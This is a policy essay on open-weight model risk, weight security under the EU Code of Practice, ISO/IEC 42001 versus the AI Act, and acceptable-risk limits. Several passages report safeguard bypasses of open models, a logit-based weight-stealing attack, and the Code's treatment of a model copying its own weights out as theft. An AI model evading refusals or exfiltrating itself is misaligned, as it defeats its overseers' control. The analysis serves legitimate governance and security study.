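On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all customers worldwide. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the US Commerce Department had told Anthropic it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person, and Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. A government could not cut off access in this way to a model stored on a customer's own hard drive.

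Guardrails on closed models can also block defenders' work in an emergency. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

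Open weights also help outside scrutiny, because some safety research requires looking inside a model. They also bring competition. AISI estimated that running one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open Chinese models. The cheaper models didn't always get as far in the attack.

Article 53 of the AI Act exempts providers from keeping the usual technical documentation for regulators and business customers if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and details of its architecture. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The largest developers therefore cannot use it for their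 best models, even if they publish the weights.

American federal policy goes further. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to encourage open models, partly so that start-ups and universities would not have to depend on a closed provider, and it let each developer choose between open and closed. A year later, the White House drew up a voluntary process for vetting advanced models for cybersecurity risks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy who said it would leave out open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) added that the exemption covers American companies' open models and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

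The exemption is odd because the government would vet models that a company can still withdraw, but not open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. It made some sense while open models were clearly weaker, and Dahlkamp and colleagues reported on 5 August that they were. Nine days later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which rivalled the best American models on some hacking tests, and Axios reported that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models.

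### The case for protecting

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can watch for misuse, filter answers, ban users and repair a safeguard that fails. These measures all depend on controlling access to the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has an effect after the weights are published, but AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

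Newer open models haven't clearly improved on this. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report bypassing GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They wrote the paper for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported a similar result from the non-profit SaferAI, which found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

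If publishing a model's weights is dangerous, so is having them stolen, and a company has to decide which attackers to guard against. The usual standard is the RAND report that the Code cites, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It describes five security levels, each able to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before.

| RAND level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
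|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group, or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

RAND judged the fifth level out of reach for companies without help from governments.

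Some companies built this scale into their policies. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly level 2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic adopted stronger protections in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Weights are large files, so a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft. The protections targeted criminal groups and ordinary insiders, not the most capable states.

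Google DeepMind added that the protections would only reduce society's risk if other developers adopted similar ones. The same is true of every such policy, because securing one developer's weights does little good when another releases the weights of a similarly capable model.

### Commitment 6, step by step

The weight-security rules in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* are in Commitment 6 and Appendix 4. A signatory works through them roughly as follows.

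1. It checks whether the model is exempt because some openly downloadable model is more capable. The Code's glossary says that this comparison concerns single versions of models. A company may therefore owe no protection to a version with its dangerous skills trained away, and full protection to the original.
2. It sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, whom the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. That is almost exactly RAND's third level. The company must also cover "other expected threat actors", so one that expects a foreign intelligence service to try has to aim higher.
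3. It puts protections in place. Appendix 4 lists a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, strong encryption, alerts when somebody copies them to an unmanaged device, and regular attempts by the company's own testers to break in. The company can phase these in as the model becomes more capable.
4. It keeps them up until the weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted".

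The definition of an insider includes the model itself. If a model copies its own weights to an outside server, that counts as theft, so Appendix 4.4 requires the company to run its models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments).

The last step doesn't specify who has to publish the weights. Read literally, it ends the company's duty even if a thief posts them online. This makes some sense, since encrypting the original achieves little once the weights are public, but it means the duty can end through the event it was meant to prevent.

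### How one company's release lifts another's duty

Suppose a company called Alder has a closed model and its rival, Birch, is about to publish an open one. Three tests measure the abilities that worry regulators most. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by Alder's model and by each of two versions Birch might release.

| Test | Alder's closed model | Best open model so far | Birch's release, version 1 | Birch's release, version 2 |
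|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | 58 | 40 | 64 | 64 |
| Laboratory biology | 62 | 55 | 70 | 70 |
| Long projects without help | 50 | 35 | 57 | 44 |

Before Birch's release, Alder's model is ahead on every test and Commitment 6 applies in full. If Birch publishes version 1, Alder's model becomes inferior on every test and Alder's duty lapses. This happens even though Alder hasn't changed anything and nobody has asked whether Birch's release was wise, and it would happen even if Birch weren't a signatory.

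Alder would be rash to drop its security measures immediately. Article 55 of the Act separately requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and doesn't include the Code's exemption. Following the Code also doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Alder needs secure systems for its next model too. The exemption matters more to a company that trails the leaders and wants to stop paying for protection altogether.

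The answer is unclear for version 2 because the Code doesn't define "inferior" or specify which tests count. Alder's model is worse than Birch's on two tests and better on the third. Its average is also lower, at 56.7 against 59.3, so a lawyer for Alder could call it inferior. But a thief would still gain a model that is better than Birch's at carrying out long projects unaided, which could be what a criminal with a half-finished attack lacks.

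Even the clear-looking results are shaky. If the software test has 100 tasks, the 6-point gap between 58 and 64 has a standard error of about

√(0.58 × 0.42/100 + 0.64 × 0.36/100) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points, treating the results as independent. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that size. Alder also runs the tests on its own model, and it now has a reason to get a low score.

Appendix 2.2 of the same document sets a stricter test, which lets a company skip some evaluations if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences, and the company must leave a wide margin for uncertainty. Commitment 6 doesn't refer to this test, but a careful developer should apply it there too. Alder would then keep protecting its model after version 2, and probably after version 1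 until it had run more tasks.

Mixed scores are common. Axios reported that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. A company that picked only CyberGym could call Fable 5 inferior, even though that result alone would not reasonably support the claim.

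### Who decides whether to publish

Commitment 6 protects against "unauthorised releases", so it doesn't cover a company's decision to publish its own model. California's law has a similar limit, since it requires large developers to describe how they secure *unreleased* weights. Neither text therefore directly conflicts with policies that favour openness.

The decision to publish weights falls instead under the Code's general test of whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues don't prescribe a separate test for open weights, but some of their wording makes the general test harder for open models to pass. Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the company distributes the model, including against retraining. Anyone can retrain an open model, so refusals that a few hours of retraining can remove should count for almost nothing. The company must also make sure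 that risks "will remain acceptable". An open developer can't withdraw the model after publishing it, so it has to judge the risks of all later uses in advance.

A company can protect a model's weights and later publish them without contradiction. Security gives the company time to test the model and keeps the decision to release with people who have seen the results. The two aims conflict when the company publishes for other reasons, such as winning customers from a rival, and loosens its test of acceptable risk to justify the release. In that case, months of protecting the weights against ten skilled thieves have only delayed their release.

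Birch's decision also affects how well Alder protects its model, and Birch has no reason to take that into account. If Birch's model is stronger in every dangerous capability, this does little harm, because a thief doesn't need Alder's. If Birch's model is stronger in some dangerous capabilities and weaker in others, and Alder relies on an average score, the release weakens Alder's protection of a model that is still worth stealing for the capabilities in which it is stronger.

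### Outside evaluators need deep access

An evaluator with only a chat window can't easily tell whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or is hiding it. Appendix 3.4 of the Code therefore gives evaluation teams access, as appropriate, to a model's internal activity, its raw output scores and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Appendix 3.5 extends these provisions to independent external evaluators.

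Under Appendix 4, the same company should limit how many people have close access to unreleased weights and how fast its interfaces give out data. The raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens can expose part of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used only the scores available through a public interface to recover an entire layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. Evaluators usually have much more access than a public interface provides.

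The Code requires companies both to give evaluators adequate access and to protect the weights, and it ranks these duties only on background checks. Access is "without prejudice to" the checks in Appendix 4.4, so an outsider who might reach the weights has to pass one first. Evaluators must also have their own information security procedures. For everything else, the company takes account of the risk and adds "appropriate" protection. A nervous company could use this wording to offer very little access, and an evaluator would struggle to prove that security wasn't the reason.

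Letting evaluators work at the company's offices or on hardware it supplies is safer than sending them the weights. They can run their own experiments without copying the model, but the company can watch them. Good security means monitoring anyone with access to the weights, yet Appendix 3.5 forbids the company from storing or analysing what evaluators type and what the model answers unless the evaluators agree. A workable compromise is to log who connects, when, and how much data leaves, without recording the content. The company could then detect someone taking a very large file while keeping the evaluators' questions private.

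Publishing the weights openly removes this problem, and Measure 3.5 accepts it as one way to give evaluators access after release. But it also lets anyone examine the model as deeply as they like, including people who don't intend to report what they find.

### Staged access and Claude Mythos Preview

Staged access is an option between publishing a model and locking it away. The developer gives the model first to people it trusts and to more people later. The Code lists this among its examples of safety measures, including holding back the weights "initially".

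Anthropic tried a restricted release in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, this was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to catch up, so it offered this one only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

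That number doesn't show how much the restriction achieved, because some of the flaws may have been harmless and older tools might have found others. The evidence that the model was unusually capable is stronger. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both tested that April, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. That was a good reason to keep the model from the public at first, though it is less certain how much the head start helped defenders.

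Z.ai used a much shorter version of the same idea, announcing that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is enough to discover some problems, but the makers of widely used software often need longer to repair a single serious flaw, and their customers then have to install the repair.

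In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter on open models, questions whether even the longer delay was necessary. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because little visible harm had followed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert still mostly held to the argument but admitted being nervous and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word.

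Lambert's best point is that a flaw is only one part of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden collapse, but a weaker reason for publishing early, because defenders were also working hard during those months and nobody knows what would have happened if attackers had started at the same time.

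Staged access also gives someone the power to choose who is trusted. At first, the developer chose. By July 2026, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). A small hospital or a foreign software maker may need the protection as much as anyone and still be denied access.

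### How far behind open models are

The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, has measured this by matching each open model with the closed model it most resembles and counting the months between their releases. It used this method in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and in an earlier assessment, reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

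| Open model | Tester | What it measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |

AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months in hacking ability, so the closed models' lead has shrunk. That lead also varies by task, which makes the Code's word "inferior" even harder to apply. If a regulator looked only at short hacking tasks, a closed model might lose its protection under Commitment 6 within about six months.

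The lead lasted longer on the hardest tasks. The Decoder, a news site, reported that in joint tests by the British and American testers, leading American models achieved complete exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, another open model, achieved none. GLM-5.3 then narrowed the gap. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, though it still trailed the leaders. Anthropic's restriction therefore gave defenders about five months before anyone could download a model with the same kind of ability, though weaker.

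Supporters of open models reply that the companies warning about the risks stand to profit from those warnings. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that big American developers are raising these concerns just as cheaper Chinese open models reduce their commercial advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that charges $85 for work a rival does for $46 would benefit a great deal from a rule against releasing weights openly.

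But the closed developers' claims can still be true despite their motive, and some are easy to check. The British institute sells no models, and it too found that open models' safeguards barely slowed its testers. Z.ai also has an interest in calling GLM-5.3 an "open shield" for defenders. It is harder to check how much damage a given release would do, so the closed developers' forecasts deserve more doubt than their test results. Governments could reduce the influence of these interests by having independent testers set the capability level at which publication becomes too risky, and by applying that limit to every developer's weights, including those of the companies that asked for the rule.

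## Two definitions of risk: ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

A developer has to judge how large the risk is before deciding whether to publish a finding or release a model's weights. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act define risk differently, so a company can follow the ISO standard carefully, rate a system as low-risk, and still fall short of the law. The problem is most serious for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, because the Act requires risk management for them.

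The two definitions of risk differ but don't directly conflict, because a company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 and still give people the protection the EU AI Act requires. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that the company has done so.

### Three definitions

ISO's general definition of risk, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Risk*, is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any departure from what the organisation expected, good or bad. ISO/IEC 42001 shortens the definition to "effect of uncertainty", as shown in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an Indian edition with identical text. But a few clauses later, the standard requires a company to identify the risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, which the company sets itself.

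The AI Act defines risk as "the probability of an occurrence of harm" combined with the severity of that harm. The European Commission notes in its webinar slides *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) that this matches the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers product safety. ISO therefore uses both definitions, one for running an organisation and one for making products. The Act uses the second because it regulates AI systems as products.

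NIST's AI Risk Management Framework defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences. This resembles the Act's definition, except that the consequences can be good or bad, as in ISO's. The framework covers harm to organisations and ecosystems as well as to people. It falls between the other two definitions because a company could use it to assess harm to job applicants or damage to its own reputation.

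| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is | The effect of uncertainty | Likelihood and size of consequences | Probability and severity of harm |
| Can a risk be good? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main concern | The organisation's objectives, with effects on individuals and societies | People, organisations and ecosystems | People's health, safety and fundamental rights |

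"High-risk" is a legal category in the Act, and a system can belong to it without scoring high on any of these measures. Dhiman (2026) explains in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the category depends mainly on whether a system's intended purpose appears on a list. That list includes recruitment tools that screen and rank applicants (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*). Even a hiring tool that never made a mistake would be high-risk, and its provider would still have to manage its risks.

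### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the Act sets out how the provider of a high-risk system must manage risk. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. (A company that only supplies the underlying general-purpose model has separate duties, some of which depend on systemic risk.) The work continues for as long as the system is in use:

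1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.
2. It estimates and evaluates them, and does so again as data arrives from real use.
3. It chooses measures in a fixed order. It first removes or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then controls the risks it can't remove, and finally gives users information and, where appropriate, training.
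4. It tests the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance.

The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, and any risk that remains must be acceptable. Article 9 doesn't cover risks to the company itself, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity.

ISO/IEC 42001 follows a similar sequence. A company sets criteria, assesses its risks against them and chooses how to treat them. But it doesn't have to try design changes first, and its own designated managers approve whatever risk remains.

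### One hiring tool, scored twice

Suppose a supermarket chain builds a tool to screen applications for jobs in its own shops. Each year 20,000 people apply, of whom 8,000 are qualified. The tool wrongly rejects 400 of the qualified people, or 2 percent of all applicants. Half of those 400 are over 50, although only 800 of the qualified applicants are. (All the figures are invented.)

The chain first scores the risk by its own expected cost. It can still fill nearly every job, because thousands of qualified people remain. Say that one wrong rejection in 20 forces it to advertise again, for €500, and one in 1,000 leads to a discrimination claim that costs €50,000. The expected cost per year is

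400 × (0.05 × €500 + 0.001 × €50,000) = €30,000.

The tool saves €600,000 a year in recruiters' time. If the chain counts anything below €100,000 as a low risk, this one is low.

The same facts show a much higher risk when the chain scores the harm to applicants. The tool wrongly rejects 200 of the 800 qualified applicants over 50, or one in four. Among younger qualified applicants, it wrongly rejects 200 of 7,200, or about 2.8 percent. At that rate, it would reject only about 22 of the older group. It therefore rejects about 178 people because of their age, or because of something that tends to go with it. EU law prohibits age discrimination in hiring, and a one-in-four chance of wrongful rejection is a high risk on any sensible scale.

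The two scores lead to different decisions. Suppose redesigning the tool would close the age gap but cost the chain €100,000 a year. By the chain's own accounts, the redesign would save it at most €30,000. Under Article 9, the chain has to reduce the risk as far as technically feasible, even if the redesign costs more than it saves.

The chain's own score also depends heavily on how many victims sue. Rejected applicants rarely learn why a company turned them down, so few of them sue. If one in 50 sued instead of one in 1,000, the expected cost would rise to €410,000 and the risk would no longer be low, even though the tool treated applicants the same as before. Possible fines raise the expected cost too, since a 1 percent yearly chance of a €15 million fine would add €150,000. But a company that relies on this calculation protects applicants only to the extent that it expects to be sued or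 fined.

ISO's definition has the advantage of counting benefits. Suppose the chain's recruiters used to reject 10 percent of qualified applicants by mistake, or 800 people a year, and the tool has halved that number. ISO's definition can treat the improvement as a positive effect. The Act's definition counts only harm, so it could discourage a company from using a tool that makes fewer mistakes than people do. In this case, though, the total is misleading because older applicants are worse off. The tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants over 50, compared with 80 under the recruiters, and fewer mistakes about younger applicants don't make up for that.

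### What a certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found the company's management system in line with the standard, but not that any particular product is safe or lawful. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals. The Commission's slides add that ISO's AI standards on risk and management focus more on organisations than on products, contain few firm requirements and leave technical gaps.

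Two features of ISO/IEC 42001 make the certificate even weaker evidence. A company decides which of its activities the management system covers, so the supermarket chain could leave out the hiring tool. A company can also leave out controls from the standard's list if it gives an acceptable reason, such as a risk assessment that found them unnecessary. The chain could therefore use its €30,000 score to justify leaving out the controls that would have revealed the age gap.

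An alert auditor should object if the chain scored only its own costs, because the standard also requires the chain to assess consequences for individuals and societies. But it doesn't specify how much weight to give them, so the chain could record those consequences, give them little weight, and keep its low rating.

European standards bodies approved ISO/IEC 42001 without changes in March 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, so it is now also EN ISO/IEC 42001. The new name may add to the confusion, because "EN" marks a European standard but doesn't bring a presumption of conformity.

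### Europe's own standards

The European Commission says it requested a new European standard on quality management because of the mismatch between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act. That standard, EN 18286, covers Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written policies and procedures that ensure they comply with the Act.

EN 18286, formerly prEN 18286, is no longer a draft. Digital Policy Alert records that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it. A provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to conform with the Article 17 requirements that the standard covers.

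The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes quality as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. It also puts the two kinds of risk in separate clauses. One covers risks to the functioning of the management system. The other, in the part on product development, covers risks from the AI system, so it would not cover the supermarket chain's €30,000.

BSI, the British standards body, describes EN 18286 as aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, while the Commission says that ISO's goals and definitions are not aligned with the Act. Both descriptions are fair, because the two standards share many of the same procedures, such as assigned roles, document control and regular reviews, but use them for different purposes. Crosswalks between the frameworks can hide this difference, because two clauses may match in form but protect different people.

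The second European standard, prEN 18228, covers risk management under Article 9. The draft on iTeh Standards' page *AI Risk Management* is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It uses Guide 51's definition of risk but widens "harm" to include interference with fundamental rights, even when the person suffers no material loss. This matters a lot in the hiring example, because the tool interfered with the 178 older applicants' right to equal treatment even though most of them might not have got the job anyway.

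Rights are hard to fit into a formula that engineers designed for injuries. A lost hand is fairly clearly worse than a broken finger, but it is much less clear how severe it is to lose a fair chance at a job. The draft doesn't require severity to be a number. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't set the levels, so the supermarket chain would still choose its own limit. However, the draft ties acceptable risk to the current values of society, so being able to afford the lawsuits would be a poor defence.

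| Standard | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management, Article 17 | In force, with a presumption of conformity |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management, Article 9 | Draft, with publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| EN ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Published, without a presumption of conformity |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | AI impact assessment | Published as guidance |

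### The postponed deadlines

The high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The new date applies to the Act's list of sensitive uses, which also includes education and credit scoring. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) gives the late standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay, since both made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

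Even the new date leaves little time. EN 18286 took about three months to take effect after adoption. If prEN 18228 appears on schedule and takes as long, it will provide a presumption of conformity from about July 2027, five months before hiring tools have to comply. But adamleonsmith warns that citation typically comes months or even years after publication, so the process could easily take longer. The draft could still change, since a German public consultation on it closed only on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

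In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are written. The request is reasonable because a technical committee's wording will influence how companies weigh people's rights.

A provider shouldn't wait for the delay to end. EU equality law already applies to the supermarket chain's hiring, and data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions. The chain can start measuring the age gap now, whatever the final standard requires.

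### How far ISO/IEC 42001 can close the gap

A defender of ISO/IEC 42001 could reply that a company may make protecting outsiders one of its objectives, and the text supports this. A note in the standard allows a company to use Guide 51's definition of risk, which the Act also uses. The company's AI policy must also commit it to meeting applicable requirements, which will include the Act for a provider of high-risk systems in the EU.

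The standard also requires an impact assessment, in which a company works out how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, adds guidance, including on when to carry out the assessment, whom to consider, and how to document the likely benefits and harms. Such an assessment should lead the supermarket chain to notice that half of the tool's mistakes affect older applicants.

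Of the ISO documents discussed here, ISO/IEC 42005 comes closest to the Act's concerns. But it contains only guidance, and the Joint Research Centre points out that a guidance document can't provide a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company only to "consider" the results of the impact assessment when it assesses risk.

Suppose the chain takes up the offer and adopts a new objective that the rate of wrong rejections among qualified applicants over 50 be no more than 2 percentage points above the rate for younger ones. The actual gap is about 22 points, so the tool fails the chain's own test, and an auditor would expect to see a plan for fixing it. For this company and this tool, the objective removes most of the difference between the two definitions.

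It closes the gap only because the chain chose to adopt it. A competitor could set a limit of 20 points, or none, and hold the same certificate. A customer can't tell the two companies apart from the certificate alone, but can ask for each company's risk criteria and list of excluded controls. Managers could also approve the remaining risk without first trying to remove it through design. The chain would still have to show the regulator how its ISO work satisfies each requirement of the Act.

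### What a certified company must add

A certified company doesn't have to start again. It can reuse its document control, staff training, internal audits and management reviews, and the draft of EN 18286 included an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. For each high-risk system, the company needs to add:

1. **Coverage.** It checks every system against the Act's list and brings the high-risk ones inside its management system.
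2. **A separate risk file.** This file counts only harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and breaks the results down by group. The company can keep its register of business risks, but savings in one file shouldn't offset harm in the other.
3. **Limits set before testing.** The company writes down what level of harm it will accept, and why, before it sees the results.
4. **Measures in the Act's order.** Where it can't design a risk out, it records the technical reason. "Too expensive" is not a technical reason.
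5. **Testing and monitoring.** It tests the system against its limits before release and feeds data from real use back into the risk file.
6. **The rest of Article 17.** Following EN 18286 is the safest way to meet these requirements, because of the presumption of conformity.
7. **The product requirements.** The Act also has rules on training data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and the company must complete a conformity assessment before the system goes into use.

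The Act lets providers of hiring tools do that last assessment themselves. An outside auditor could therefore inspect the supermarket chain's management system every year while nobody outside the company checks the age gap before the tool goes live. Since the chain already pays an auditor, it would be sensible to also have an independent expert repeat the test on older applicants.

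## How much risk is acceptable: company policies, the EU Code and state law

Developers of the most advanced models have to choose their own limit for acceptable harm, as the supermarket chain did with its hiring tool, but the harms are much larger. Neither the EU's Code nor the three American state laws set a numerical risk limit above which a model must stay off the market. The Code requires a developer to set a limit, justify it and stay within it. The state laws require a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, whatever limit it contains.

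These standards differ in strictness but don't conflict directly, because a developer can satisfy all of them by keeping to the strictest limit. The hardest case is when a rival releases a dangerous model and a company's policy lets it relax its safeguards in response. California's law permits this if the company's framework does, and the company can change its framework. The Code probably forbids it unless the company's own model is acceptably safe.

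### How the Code decides

Under Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory decides whether to go ahead in four steps.

1. It defines tiers of capability for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers, and why this keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.
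3. It compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin.
4. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. This applies to developing and using the model as well as selling it. Otherwise it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The safety margin allows for tests that understate a model's abilities, for later improvements and for safeguards that fail. Suppose a tier starts at 50 percent on a set of laboratory tasks, and a new model scores 41. In the past, better prompting has added up to 8 points to such scores, and improvements after release have added up to 5. Then

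41 + 8 + 5 = 54,

and the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the company.

The EU Code also does not define "acceptable" risk. The company must give the AI Office a detailed justification and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The Office can reject a weak justification, but it has no fixed limit to compare the justification with.

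The Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule lets a company skip some evaluations and, as METR notes, also frees it from engaging outside evaluators before release. The company compares its model with a reference model, which must either have been found to have acceptable risks in the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The company must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. It therefore can't use a rival's dangerous model as its reference, even if the two models are similar.

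### What the state laws leave to the developer

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition determines which risks a developer has to assess, but not how likely a catastrophe may be before the developer has to stop. On paper, a company could accept a 5 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe, describe that limit honestly, follow its framework and still comply.

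The law's force comes from fining developers that break their published frameworks. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports his remark and the group's allegations against OpenAI.

The Code and the state laws also cover different models and harms.

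| | The Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations, with exceptions | More than 10^26 operations |
| Size of harm | "Significant impact", with no figure | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident |
| Hacking | Any large-scale offensive use | Attacks the model carries out autonomously |
| Harmful manipulation | Covered | Not covered |
| Condition for release | Acceptable risk | The developer's own framework |

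A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations normally falls under the EU's rules but not California's. The single-incident test also excludes losses spread across many incidents. If criminals used a model to commit 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the limit.

Manipulation is the clearest gap. A model that helped a government mislead voters on a large scale could change an election without injuring anyone or damaging property. For this risk, the difference is only in strictness, because California's law doesn't prevent a developer from assessing manipulation too.

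### The companies' current limits

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. The first concerns helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second concerns replacing the rare experts that a team would need to develop new ones. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. The fourth concerns automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

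This policy sets no separate threshold for hacking or manipulation. Anthropic writes that it uses separate documents to handle legal requirements that go further, including SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

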